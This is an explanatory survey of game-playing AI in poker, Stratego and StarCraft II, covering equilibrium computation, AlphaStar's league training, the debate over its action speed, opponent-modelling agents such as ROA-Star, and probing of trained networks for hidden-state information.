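Cepheus plays two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes how its strategy was computed with a variant of counterfactual regret minimization. In this method, which needs no data about any real opponent, two copies of a program play each other. At each decision, they record their regret, which is how much better each alternative would have done, and they then choose actions in proportion to their accumulated regret. In the opening game, a copy that expands against a rush has a 20 per cent chance of winning, whereas rushing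 would have given it 50 per cent and defending 75 per cent. The regrets are 30 and 55, so next time it rushes with probability 35 per cent and defends with probability 65 per cent. The other copy adjusts as well, and their average policies over many games approach the equilibrium.

The computation for Cepheus took 68.5 days on 200 machines and reduced its exploitability to 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Bowling and colleagues illustrate this with someone who plays the perfect counter-strategy for 70 years, 12 hours a day, at 200 hands an hour. Cepheus would still have about a one in twenty chance of being ahead. They also found that the dealer wins an average of between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand when both sides play optimally, an advantage that cancels out because the players take turns as dealer. An equilibrium policy therefore guarantees only the value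 of the player's position, which could be less than an even chance of winning for the weaker race in an unbalanced StarCraft match-up.

No-limit hold'em allows bets of almost any size and has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, far too many for a program to store a strategy for each. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *DeepStack*, describe a program that works out a new strategy every time it has to act. It searches a few actions ahead and uses a neural network to estimate the value of what follows. Between decisions it keeps two lists:

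- How likely it is to hold each possible hand, given how it has played so far.
- How much the opponent could expect to win with each hand they might hold.

The poker program DeepStack keeps two lists during a hand: the probability that it holds each possible hand itself, and an estimate of how much each possible hand is worth to the opponent. Neither list changes when the opponent bets, so DeepStack's play does not depend on interpreting that opponent's bets. It won an average of 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand against 33 professionals over 44,852 hands. Eleven of them finished the full 3,000-hand match, and DeepStack beat ten of those by a statistically significant margin.

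Libratus beat four leading specialists over 120,000 hands in January 2017. The Gradient's *Libratus* gives the margin as 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, or 147 in the units above. According to Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, it started from a "blueprint", an approximate equilibrium for a simplified version of the game, and worked out the later part of each hand in more detail as it played. Earlier programs that did this assumed the opponent would follow the blueprint too, so an opponent could exploit them by playing differently. Libratus instead looked for a refined plan that would leave the opponent no better off than the blueprint did, whatever cards they held and however they played.

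When the professionals chose bet sizes that its blueprint lacked, Libratus did use those choices to decide which missing parts of its own strategy to compute next. But it filled them in with equilibrium play rather than a strategy designed to counter the professionals.

### Stratego

DeepMind's Stratego program, DeepNash, does not use search, because Stratego hides far more information than poker does. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues also chose not to calculate probabilities for what the opponent's hidden pieces are (*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). The network receives the public information and the last 40 moves, and outputs a probability for each action.

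DeepNash learned by self-play, which can cycle in games like this. A program that mostly rushes learns to defend, then to expand against the defence, then to rush again. To prevent this, Perolat and colleagues penalised the policy for moving away from a fixed reference policy, which makes learning settle at one point. That point becomes the next reference, and in theory the sequence leads to an equilibrium. They illustrate the method with matching pennies, where the equilibrium is to show heads half the time. Starting from players who show heads 99.9 per cent of the time, the first round settles at 89.6 per cent for one and 26.3 per cent for the other, and further rounds move both towards 50 per cent.

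DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the Gravon website in 2022 and placed third in the site's rankings. Sokota and colleagues argue that this record overstates DeepNash's strength because most strong players had already left the site. Its opponents also did not know that they were facing a program with a fixed policy, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses to exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and it lost most of its games against the highest-ranked players.

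Ataraxos, the latest and strongest Stratego program, was published in *Nature* on 30 September 2026, according to Zewe (2026) in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*. It lost only one of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, and that match is a much better test of whether a program has to adapt to its opponent. Ataraxos learned nothing about Niemeijer during the series. Sokota and colleagues told him beforehand that it would not adjust to his play, and they spread the games over three weeks so that he could prepare, which also let him learn about the program as the series went on. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against people attending the 2025 world championship.

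The main training run took a week on 16 H100 graphics processors, and training the network that estimates hidden pieces took four days on four of them. Sokota and colleagues put the total cost below $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash.

Ataraxos played the same policy against everyone, yet players who watched it described it much as StarCraft fans describe a professional who reads opponents well. They found its pieces hard to identify, and said that its gambles worked and its opponents seemed to do what it wanted. An impression of mind-reading is therefore weak evidence that a program is modelling the individual it faces.

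### Hidden pieces still matter

Ataraxos estimates which of Niemeijer's pieces is the Flag, but it does not predict his habits. Before each move, its belief network generates possible arrangements of the enemy pieces. Ataraxos then tries out candidate moves in those arrangements, using its own move network to play both sides. In the Niemeijer match, it used 1,000 simulations of 40 moves each and took about 1.3 seconds per decision.

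Sokota and colleagues tested how much these estimates contribute to Ataraxos's Elo rating. Without search, the program was rated 2095. Search raised its rating to 2148 when it treated the opponent's past moves as random, and to 2218 when it used the trained belief network. A 70-point lead normally means scoring about 60 per cent against the lower-rated player. The uncertainty ranges of the two ratings with search overlap slightly, so the benefit of the belief network could be smaller than 70 points.

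The belief network learned from games that Ataraxos played against itself, so it estimates what a player like Ataraxos would have after the observed moves. A human may arrange the pieces differently. The simulations have the same bias because Ataraxos plays both sides. To limit the effect of this bias, the search penalizes departing too far from the move network's original choices. When Sokota and colleagues removed this penalty, the rating fell to 1733, well below that of the version without search, because the search had adapted to quirks of its own network that other opponents did not share. Goodman and Lucas's planners had a similar problem in Ground War, where using a wrong opponent model could be worse than using none.

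A program can use evidence about hidden pieces without a separate belief network, as DeepNash did. In Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces per side, Ataraxos played its first three series without search or beliefs because its belief network was still training. It won all three, against the players ranked first, third and fourth in the world, with a combined record of 91 wins, 50 losses and 9 draws. A second series against Niemeijer, the top-ranked player, suggests that search helped. He won 21 of 50 games against the version without search and 14 of 50 against the version with it, even though he had had more time to study the program by then.

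Similar evidence comes from Generals.io, a real-time strategy game. Straka and colleagues trained one network against its current self, with no search and no pool of other opponents. The same network then played on the public ladder for two months and came first in all ten weekly standings. It won 189 games and lost 67 against the player the community considers the best ever.

The network receives a record of how the opponent's total army and territory have changed over the past 512 turns, but it was not trained to output the location of the enemy base. Straka and colleagues nevertheless found one part of the network whose attention tended to settle on that location. After first contact with the enemy but before the base came into view, its attention peaked on the correct patch of the map 32 per cent of the time, against 1.6 per cent for a random guess. The network had therefore formed at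 least some information about the hidden state without a separate component for it, though the study did not establish whether the network uses this information to choose its moves.

### Exploiting an opponent without becoming exploitable

An equilibrium policy wins less from a weak opponent than a strategy designed to exploit that opponent would. Bowling and colleagues measured the difference by matching Cepheus against older poker programs. A perfect counter-strategy would win about 441 per hand from Hyperborean 2009, but Cepheus won only 19. A perfect counter-strategy would win less from Hyperborean 2008, 267 per hand, yet that program lost slightly more to Cepheus. Cepheus also played people on its website without changing its play to provoke mistakes. Among those who had played at least 500 hands, it won 87 per hand from the best fifth and 225 from the worst fifth.

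A restricted Nash response is a compromise between equilibrium play and a full counter-strategy. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) credits it to Johanson and colleagues in 2007. The player starts with a model of the opponent and a number p, which expresses how far to trust the model. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes the calculation as an altered game that begins with a random draw. With probability p, the opponent must follow the model, and otherwise they may play freely. Only the opponent knows the result of the draw. The player's equilibrium policy in this altered game is the restricted Nash response. It is ordinary equilibrium play when p is 0 and a best response to the model when p is 1.

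If the model in the opening game is the opponent who rushes 60 per cent of the time, the best policy depends on p as follows.

| Trust in the model (p) | Player's policy | Wins if the model is right | Wins in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 44% | Equilibrium mix | 50% | 50% |
| 44% to 83% | 27% rush, 73% defence | 58.3% | 43.3% |
| Above 83% | Always defence | 61% | 30% |

The policy in the middle row achieves about three-quarters of the possible gain with a third of the risk. Pure defence gives the opponent a reason to expand, and the occasional rush makes expanding much less attractive. *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling* (2014) reports that restricted Nash responses also worked in poker, exploiting opponents while performing reasonably when the opponent model was wrong.

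A related method, the data-biased response, applies the restriction separately at each decision. This would suit a StarCraft player who has seen dozens of an opponent's openings but only a few of their long games, because the player could trust the model early on and fall back on equilibrium play later.

Safe exploitation, in the strict sense, requires that the player still expect at least the value of the game, which is 50 per cent in the example, so the middle row would not qualify. Jeary and Turrini (2023) point out in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* that researchers have achieved this mainly in small games, where they know the equilibrium in advance. For larger games, Jeary and Turrini replace the value of the game with the worst result that the player's approximate policy could suffer. If an approximate mix of openings could fall to 45 per cent against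 the best reply, the guarantee would be 45 per cent instead of 50.

A player also needs evidence to build a model of the opponent. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) describes an approach that counts what the opponent did in each situation, which works only if the player learns the opponent's private information after each game. In poker, a player who folds usually keeps their cards hidden. This information is easier to get in StarCraft because a replay shows everything both sides did. But a best-of-seven match provides at most six games of evidence before the last one, and the opponent may also be changing their play. Experiments in this field often use very small games, partly because researchers can then check the results exactly. *StratFormer* (2026), which presents a system that adapts to its opponents, uses a game with 936 information sets, whereas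 limit hold'em has more than 10¹³ even after equivalent situations are removed.

### Limits of the guarantee

Nobody can compute an exact equilibrium for a full RTS game. Limit hold'em took 900 core-years, and StarCraft is vastly larger. RTS programs therefore have to approximate one, as AlphaStar did by training against a league of opponents. Measuring such a program's exploitability is also infeasible, because it requires finding the best possible counter-strategy. Perolat and colleagues faced the same problem in Stratego. In theory, DeepNash's training should approach an equilibrium, but they could not measure how close the finished program came.

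A program can do well in competition despite a large weakness. Moravčík and colleagues tested leading poker programs from 2014 and 2016 with a method that searches for profitable replies using the probabilities behind each program's choices. It won between 3.3 and 4.7 big blinds per hand, more than four times what a player would lose by folding every time. The programs had done well in competitions because their rivals did not know how to attack them. The same method found no way to beat the researchers' own program, DeepStack, although a more thorough search might.

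In an RTS game, an approximation may leave out a whole type of opening. Suppose a program has trained only against economy and defence. It will learn to expand every time, because a greedy economy beats defence and is even with itself. This is a correct equilibrium for the game with only those two openings, but an opponent who rushes will beat the program 80 per cent of the time.

The guarantee also fails with more than two players. Suppose three players each send an army through a northern or a southern pass. If one army is alone, its owner loses two points and the others gain one each. If all three choose the same pass, nobody scores. It is an equilibrium for every player to choose at random with equal probability, and each then scores zero on average. But if two players always go north, a third who keeps choosing at random is alone half the time and loses a point per game on average. The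 other two can cause this loss without having agreed to, but if only one of them had stopped choosing at random, the third player's average score would still be zero.

A player who notices the pattern can go north as well and lose nothing. So in a free-for-all, a player may have to learn what the others tend to do just to break even. Straka and colleagues trained and tested their agent only in one-on-one games, although their simulator also supports free-for-all and team games.

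## What AlphaStar learned by playing a league of opponents

AlphaStar is the main historical test of the claim that a StarCraft program has to model its opponent. DeepMind built it as one neural network for each race, which takes in the player's observations and returns an action. It had no search, no separate component for predicting what the opponent had or would do, and no way of learning about a particular person between games. In 2019 it reached Grandmaster, the league for the top 200 players in each region.

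### From observations to actions

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, write AlphaStar's policy as

π(aₜ | sₜ, z)

This is the probability of taking action aₜ at time t. Here, sₜ is everything the agent has observed and done since the game began, and z is an optional description of a strategy to follow.

The network receives a structured feed instead of a screen image. The feed lists up to 512 units and buildings with their type, health and position, and adds a coarse map and some totals. The list omits enemy units hidden by the fog of war but keeps snapshots of enemy buildings the player has already seen.

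A recurrent network carries information from each step to the next, so AlphaStar can still use what a scout saw three minutes ago. Training strengthens whatever memory leads to better actions. That could include an estimate of the enemy army, although the design doesn't explicitly require AlphaStar to remember scouting reports or make forecasts from them.

The network then builds an action in parts: what to do, which units should do it, where, and how long to wait before it receives its next observation of the game. About 10²⁶ combinations are possible at each step.

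### Learning from human games

Vinyals and colleagues first trained AlphaStar to imitate people. Using 971,000 replays from players in the top 22 per cent, they trained the network to predict each player's next action from what that player could see. They then refined it on 16,000 games won by very strong players. Imitation alone produced agents with an average rating of 3,699, above 84 per cent of ranked players.

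The strategy description z also came from the replays. It records the first 20 units and buildings a player made, along with the units, buildings and upgrades that appeared later in the game. During imitation, the network usually received the z of the game it was copying, so it learned to carry out many strategies when given their descriptions. In 10 per cent of cases the researchers left z blank, and the network had to choose a strategy without it. It also played without z in its rated games against people.

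Imitation complicates the claim that AlphaStar had no opponent model, because the people in the replays were scouting, guessing and reacting to each other. An agent that copies players who build detectors after seeing a Dark Shrine will build detectors too, whether or not it expects Dark Templar. AlphaStar could therefore have gained some of the benefit of human opponent modelling by copying players' habits.

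The agent then trained by reinforcement learning, playing games for a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. New strategies are hard to discover in StarCraft by trial and error. If an agent that fights well on the ground starts building aircraft, it will use them badly at first and lose, so it will stop building them long before it learns to use them well. Vinyals and colleagues reduced this problem by penalising the agent for moving too far from the imitation policy. In some games they also rewarded it for following a z taken from a human replay.

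AlphaStar's developers measured the effect of each component by training without it, a test called an ablation. Most of these tests used simplified training, with one map, only Protoss-against-Protoss matches and fewer games. On the rating scale used below, a bot that does nothing scores 0 and the game's "Very Easy" bot scores 418.

| Use of human data | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
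| Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for leaving the imitation policy | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

Self-play without human data was enough for chess and Go, but in StarCraft, at this scale of training, it produced an agent weaker than the easiest bot.

### Choosing opponents

Reinforcement learning finds a good response to the opponents an agent meets, so the choice of opponents matters greatly. Fictitious self-play avoids the cycling described in the previous section by training against all earlier versions of the agent equally, and in theory the mixture of these versions approaches a Nash equilibrium. But an agent that already beats most of its predecessors learns little from playing them again.

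AlphaStar's league adjusts the mixture. When agent A needs an opponent, the probability of choosing player B is

P(B) = f(P[A beats B]) / Σ f(P[A beats C])

where the sum runs over every candidate C, and f turns A's win rate into a weight. The standard choice is f(x) = (1 − x)ᵖ, which favours the opponents that A finds hardest. A higher p makes the preference stronger. The alternative, f(x) = x(1 − x), favours opponents at about A's own level, which helps an agent that would otherwise lose nearly every game. The table shows how often A would meet three opponents under each rule, with p set to 2 for illustration.

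| A's win rate against the opponent | Equal choice | Hardest first | Closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 32% |

When opponents are chosen with equal probability, an agent can raise its average win rate by beating weak opponents more often while still losing to a rare strategy. Under "hardest first" selection, the agent keeps facing that strategy until it can deal with it. This pushes the agent towards the best worst-case result, which also defines equilibrium play in a two-player zero-sum game.

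The league trained twelve agents at once, in three roles:

- The three main agents, one for each race, learn to beat everyone. They play 35 per cent of their games against the current main agents and 50 per cent against the whole league, hardest first. The rest are against past main exploiters and older main agents that they have forgotten how to beat.
- The three main exploiters look for weaknesses in the main agents and play only against them or their earlier versions. Once an exploiter beats all three current main agents in over 70 per cent of games, or runs out of time, the league saves a copy and the exploiter starts again from the imitation policy.
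- The six league exploiters look for strategies that beat the entire league. They have a 25 per cent chance of starting again whenever the league saves a copy.

Exploiters don't have to be good all-round players. DeepMind's October 2019 blog post *AlphaStar* compares them to friends who help a player practise by exposing the player's flaws, without trying to beat everyone else themselves. Exploiters help prevent the failure described in the previous section, where a program that has never met a rush expands every time. An exploiter can learn to rush. A saved copy of it then joins the pool of opponents, and the main agents keep meeting that copy until they learn to defend. This works only if some exploiter finds the strategy.

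Training lasted 44 days and added almost 900 players to the league. In the simplified tests, a league of main agents alone produced a rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised it to 1,693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Self-play without past opponents produced a rating of 1,519, close to that of main agents alone, but its agents were much more forgetful, as their lowest win rate against their own earlier versions averaged 46 per cent, compared with about 70 per cent for methods that included past opponents.

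Vinyals and colleagues also counted rock-paper-scissors cycles among all the players in the league, trios in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in at least 70 per cent of games. They found around 3,000,000 cycles that included at least one exploiter and around 200 made up only of main agents. The greater number of exploiters explains only part of this difference. If main agents were a quarter of the players, about one in 64 trios would be made up only of main agents, but only about one in 15,000 of the cycles were.

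StarCraft has a vast number of strategies that beat one another in cycles, but training produced single policies that mostly avoided these cycles. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones and the exploiters. A main agent could do this by recognising each strategy during the game and switching to the right counter, or by using robust openings that have no particular counter. The number of cycles is consistent with either explanation.

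### The value function that saw both sides

One of the ablations looks like strong evidence for opponent modelling. During reinforcement learning, AlphaStar trains a value function, which estimates how the game will end. If the game goes better than estimated, training makes the agent's recent actions more likely, and if it goes worse, less likely. Vinyals and colleagues gave the value function the opponent's observations as well as the agent's own. Agents trained this way won an average of 82 per cent of games against a fixed set of ten exploiters, compared with 22 per cent when the value function received only the agent's observations.

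But AlphaStar uses the value function only in training. The policy that chose the actions saw only its own side in both versions. The extra information helped by making what the policy learned from each game more reliable.

Suppose the opponent secretly builds an air army in half of all games, and the agent wins 10 per cent of those games and 90 per cent of the others. A value function without information about the air army will predict a 50 per cent chance of winning every time. After a loss, training will discourage whatever the agent did, even if it played well and lost because of the aircraft. If the value function's input includes the opponent's army, it will predict 10 or 90 per cent, and most results will be close to the prediction. Counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0, the variance of the error falls from 0.25 to 0.09, so detecting a small improvement in play would take a little over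 a third as many games.

The ablation shows that hidden information makes learning much harder, and that training can get around this by using information the fog of war normally hides. It doesn't show whether the trained policy itself estimates the hidden army, because the researchers measured wins rather than predictions.

### Results on the ladder

In the summer of 2019, AlphaStar played anonymously on Battle.net, Blizzard's online matchmaking service, against people who had opted in to the experiment. The final version played 30 games with each race. Its ratings were 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg, which put it at Grandmaster level with all three and above 99.8 per cent of ranked players on the European server. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* (2019) gives its record as 61 wins in 90 games.

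These ratings are comparable to those of a professional, though not one of the best. Vinyals and colleagues checked their rating method on the last 200 games of Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional who worked with the team, and got a rating of 6,334. Blizzard's rating model gives AlphaStar's Protoss agent about a 46 per cent chance of beating a player with that rating. David Churchill, who had argued in 2016 that a program could learn to bluff, told *Nature*, where the article first appeared, that AlphaStar was the strongest system for any StarCraft game but "not yet even close to playing at a world champion level".

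The result refutes the strongest form of the claim, that no program could reach a professional standard without a component built to predict the opponent. It is weaker evidence of how AlphaStar would perform against opponents who had prepared for it, because the trial hid its identity and did not test it in repeated play against the same people.

### Strategy or control?

A program that wins battles through faster and more precise control has less need to anticipate. The argument over AlphaStar's speed therefore also concerns whether its wins count against the claim.

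In December 2018, an early version of AlphaStar beat TLO 5–0 and then Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0. Both matches were Protoss against Protoss on a single map. MaNa was one of the ten strongest Protoss players, but TLO normally played Zerg. The players faced a different agent in each game. According to TeamLiquid's match report, *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, one agent built large numbers of Disruptors, while others relied on Stalkers that can teleport over short distances. A player who studied one game could therefore learn little about the next opponent.

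DeepMind announced the results in January 2019 in an earlier blog post, also titled *AlphaStar* (2019), and attributed them to better decisions. AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took about 350 milliseconds to react. DeepMind later added that TLO's keyboard settings had inflated his figure, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

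Average action rates hide those bursts. Oriol Vinyals, who led the project with David Silver, said in an online question session that AlphaStar could average up to 600 actions per minute over 5 seconds, 400 over 15 seconds, 320 over 30 seconds and 300 over a minute. It could therefore save its actions for a battle and then make 50 in 5 seconds.

In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) checked the replays to see what the actions were for. In the second game against MaNa, MaNa peaked at 615 actions per minute and AlphaStar at 495. MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching rapidly between groups of units without giving them new orders, while AlphaStar reached its peak in combat by giving precise commands to individual units. In 15 games between professionals, Korzekwa found that players typically peaked at 200 to 350 actions per minute in combat,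 and he could not confidently identify anyone exceeding 450 without this kind of padding. AlphaStar had a five-second combat peak of nearly 500 or more in every game it won against MaNa.

The forum post *Did AlphaStar just click faster?* cites an analysis by Aleksi Pietikäinen with even higher figures, over 1,000 actions per minute for five seconds at a time. The gap may come from different ways of counting, since a single AlphaStar command can register as several actions. The same post makes the best counterargument, that speed was clearly not enough by itself because earlier bots had no speed limit and still played far below professional standard.

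MaNa also noticed the control, and a press report, *Google deepmind ai starcraft 2 victory*, quotes him as saying that human opponents are "not going to be microing their Stalkers this nicely". His comment in DeepMind's announcement is more relevant to opponent modelling. He said the matches had made him realise how much his play depended on "forcing mistakes and being able to exploit human reactions". He was used to opponents he could read, and AlphaStar did not react as they did.

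Korzekwa thinks AlphaStar probably won these matches through speed, but adds that this is harder to establish than many critics assumed. One difficulty is that better control changes which strategies work. In the previous section's table of openings, if better control added 20 percentage points to a player's chance of winning, heavy defence would win 95 per cent of games against a rush, 50 per cent against a greedy economy and 70 per cent against another heavy defence. A player with that advantage can defend every time without falling below even odds, and has little reason to scout. Always choosing the same army would then be a good strategy, but one that depends on the player's better control.

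MaNa won an eleventh game, played live on 24 January, against a new agent that had trained for only seven days and had to move a camera around the map, as people do. The Escapist's *Human Ingenuity Beats AI's Machine Precision* describes AlphaStar turning its whole army back to deal with two raiding units. TeamLiquid's report credits MaNa's careful scouting and his army of Immortals, which are strong against Stalkers. MaNa had found and exploited a predictable reaction, the kind of opponent modelling that people said AI lacked.

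AlphaStar's loss to MaNa is weak evidence that it could not model him, because leaving a few units at home would have dealt with the raid, and an agent could learn to do that without any idea of what MaNa was thinking. Korzekwa suspects that the camera and the short training mattered more than any lasting flaw. But he also found that the agents on the ladder later that year sometimes stuck to a failing plan or blocked themselves into their own base with buildings.

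The ladder games are a fairer test of strategy because DeepMind had tightened the limits on AlphaStar's actions. AlphaStar could make at most 22 different actions in any five seconds, and moving the camera counted as one. With each race, it averaged fewer actions per minute than its human opponents. It also took about 110 milliseconds to carry out an action and observed the game only every 370 milliseconds on average, so it could be slow to notice something unexpected.

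TLO said AlphaStar's control was excellent but did not feel superhuman. He was a co-author of the paper and helped set the limits, so he was not an independent judge. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, another professional who advised the team, described AlphaStar's strategies and style as entirely its own. MaNa thought the new limits made the games compelling, though he could still spot weaknesses.

The ablations also offer some evidence that AlphaStar's strength depended on more than speed. Agents trained with a lower action limit were weaker, so control did matter, but agents trained with a higher limit were also weaker. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the agents with the higher limit may have spent their training refining combat instead of learning varied strategies.

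The December matches are poor evidence that AlphaStar could out-think a professional, because it had an advantage that could have decided the battles by itself. The ladder results are much better evidence of strategic skill, but an agent can choose sound builds and good times to fight without predicting what a particular opponent will do next. Korzekwa concludes that either AI can plan ahead and handle basic game theory, or StarCraft requires less of these abilities than it seemed to.

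### Doing the same with less computing

Later teams had far less computing power than DeepMind, and their work shows which parts of AlphaStar's skill depended on scale. *TStarBot-X* first rebuilt AlphaStar's league for Zerg, but processed training data at about a thirtieth of the speed. In several attempts, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, and the whole league produced only a few types of unit. The exploiters were not finding enough strategies for the main agent to learn anything else.

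The team fixed this partly by supplying knowledge that AlphaStar had learned from experience. They trained some exploiters on groups of human replays that featured particular units or strategies, so the league had variety from the start. They also wrote simple rules about the game, including which units are strong against others, and trained the main agent to follow them in a few critical situations. For example, Hydralisks are strong against Mutalisks, which are flying units, and players need certain buildings before they can make Hydralisks. An agent may need an enormous number of games to discover what a person can read in the manual.

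After 57 days, the agent won all 24 of its games against two players from Master, the league below Grandmaster, and 11 of 12 against two Grandmasters. All the games were Zerg against Zerg. The rules specify how to respond to a threat but not how to predict one, so they are not an opponent model. But they suggest that learning to respond to opponents was among the more resource-intensive parts of AlphaStar's training.

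### ROA-Star

Huang and colleagues watched AlphaStar's ladder replays and concluded that it rarely scouted effectively and responded slowly when opponents changed plans. They then trained their 2023 agent, ROA-Star, with a network for predicting the opponent. ROA-Star comes closest to a direct test of whether an explicit opponent model would have made AlphaStar better.

On 3,000 unseen human games, their predictor scored 0.73 for identifying the technologies an opponent was researching and 0.75 for buildings hidden outside the opponent's base, where 1 is perfect. The researchers kept the predictor fixed during league training, when the playing agent received the predictor's summary of the opponent.

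The scouting reward depends on the predictor's error. For each question about the opponent, the error is −log P, where P is the probability the predictor gave to the true answer. The total error, H, is the sum of these. Every 30 seconds, the agent receives a reward equal to the largest fall in H during that time. Suppose the predictor gives a hidden Stargate a probability of 0.25, and a scout's view of the base raises it to 0.75. If the Stargate is there, the error falls from 1.39 to 0.29 and the agent receives a reward of 1.1. The agent is not penalised when H rises, because the opponent's plans become harder to predict as the game goes on.

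Huang and colleagues also changed the exploiters in ROA-Star. They found that AlphaStar's exploiters gradually stopped finding weaknesses as the main agent improved, so they gave most of ROA-Star's exploiters a particular human strategy to follow. These were either strategies the main agent was already winning with or ones it had not yet learned to carry out.

To separate the effects of the two changes, the researchers trained five versions, including their own copy of AlphaStar, for five days each with the same computing power. Every pair played 100 games. The table shows each version's win rate against the opponent it beat least often.

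| Version | Lowest win rate |
|---|---|
| Copy of AlphaStar | 6% |
| With exploiters following random strategies | 12% |
| With opponent modelling | 19% |
| With exploiters following chosen strategies | 21% |
| ROA-Star (opponent modelling and chosen strategies) | 50% |

Opponent modelling made the agent harder to beat by about as much as the better exploiters did, and the two together helped far more than either alone. A plausible reason is that an opponent model is most useful to an agent that has met many strategies in training and learned a good answer to each.

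Huang and colleagues also tested the AlphaStar copy, with and without opponent modelling, against agents that always followed one strategy.

| Opponent's strategy | Without opponent modelling | With opponent modelling |
|---|---|---|
| Attack with Void Rays (aircraft) | 54% | 60% |
| Dark Templar from a hidden building | 50% | 56% |
| Teleporting Stalkers | 22% | 52% |
| Attack with Disruptors | 48% | 58% |

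More than half of the total gain came from the Stalker strategy, and the other improvements were between 6 and 10 percentage points. The agent's behaviour also changed as one would expect if it was reading the opponent. Both versions usually followed a particular sequence of advanced buildings, but the one with opponent modelling departed from it more readily. For instance, it built more defensive cannons against Dark Templar and more often began with a Robotics Facility against Stalkers. In a separate set of 2,000 games, it discovered new enemy buildings much sooner.

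This is the best evidence so far that explicit opponent modelling helps a full-game StarCraft agent. Gehring and colleagues had found almost no gain from a similar prediction task, but their bot was limited to fixed build orders and received no reward for scouting.

There are two reasons for caution. The opponent-modelling version received both the predictor's summary and the scouting reward, so we can't tell which mattered more. If most of the benefit came from the reward, AlphaStar's weakness would be that it scouted too little, not that it misinterpreted what it saw. The comparison also used a copy of AlphaStar trained for only five days, with far less computing power than DeepMind had. A predictor trained in advance gives an agent a head start, and an agent with enough games might have learned the same things without it.

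The finished ROA-Star trained for 50 days, on less than a quarter as many game steps as AlphaStar's main agents. It played 65 games against professionals. These included 20 each against three players ranked 19th, 25th and 39th in the world among Protoss specialists, of which it won 10, 12 and 10 respectively. It was ahead of all three at first, but its win rate fell as they became familiar with its play. Against herO, who was ranked second, it won one best-of-three match 2–0 and lost another 2–1. All the games were Protoss against Protoss on one map, so ROA-Star was tested on a much narrower version of StarCraft than AlphaStar was.

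### Full-game agents in 2026

ROA-Star's games still appear to be the most extensive published test of a full-game StarCraft II agent against leading professionals. *TacticCraft* (July 2025) traced the field's progress from AlphaStar to Tencent's TStarBot agents and DI-Star, an open-source agent from the Chinese company SenseTime. It noted that such agents mainly pursue a high win rate and neglect other aspects of play. It introduced a way to adjust an agent's tactics through plain-language instructions, with little extra computing.

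Programs have dominated the best professionals in chess and Go, but no published agent seems to have done so in StarCraft with all three races under human-like limits. This may be due more to a lack of attempts than to the limits of what agents can do. DeepMind declared its StarCraft challenge complete in 2019, and few others have paid for training on that scale. Training costs have fallen sharply in comparable games, as with Ataraxos in Stratego.

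## Whether trained agents model their opponents, and how opponents find their gaps

AlphaStar's results don't show whether its network estimates what an opponent has or plans to do. Researchers can look for such an estimate by probing, which means training a simple classifier to predict a fact about the game from the trained network's internal state.

### How a probe works

At each moment in a game, the network's memory is a long list of numbers, h. Researchers record h over many games, together with a hidden fact y, such as whether the opponent has an aircraft factory (y = 1) or not (y = 0). They leave the network unchanged and fit a formula such as

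P(y = 1 | h) = σ(w · h + b)

Here w holds a weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability. If the formula predicts y in new games, h contains information about y. Researchers often keep the probe this simple because a more powerful one could work out y itself from other facts the network had stored.

A common measure of success is the AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random case where the fact is true higher than a random case where it is false. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

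A probe's good score means little without a comparison. Suppose opponents have aircraft in 20 per cent of the moments sampled before the tenth minute and 80 per cent of those sampled after it. A probe that detected only the game clock would be right 80 per cent of the time, without any information about the particular opponent. To rule this out, researchers can fit the same probe to the raw observations or to an untrained network, and check that it does better on the trained network. Even if it does, the agent may not use the information. Researchers can test this by altering the relevant part of h and seeing whether the agent's actions change.

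### Capture the Flag and Dota 2

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, probed agents that played Capture the Flag in the shooting game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two each try to carry the other's flag home, and each agent sees only its own first-person view. The researchers wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game and asked them about the past, present and future, which produced 200 facts. They then fitted probes to predict these facts, using 4.5 million game situations.

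The probe predicted whether both flags were lying away from their bases with an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.70 for an agent trained by plain self-play. The researchers also found a single neuron that was active only when the agent's teammate was carrying a flag. These results show that the agents represented the state of the game well, but the results are weak evidence of opponent modelling, because the game displays the status of the flags on screen and some of the questions were about the agent itself, such as whether it would soon be in the opponent's base.

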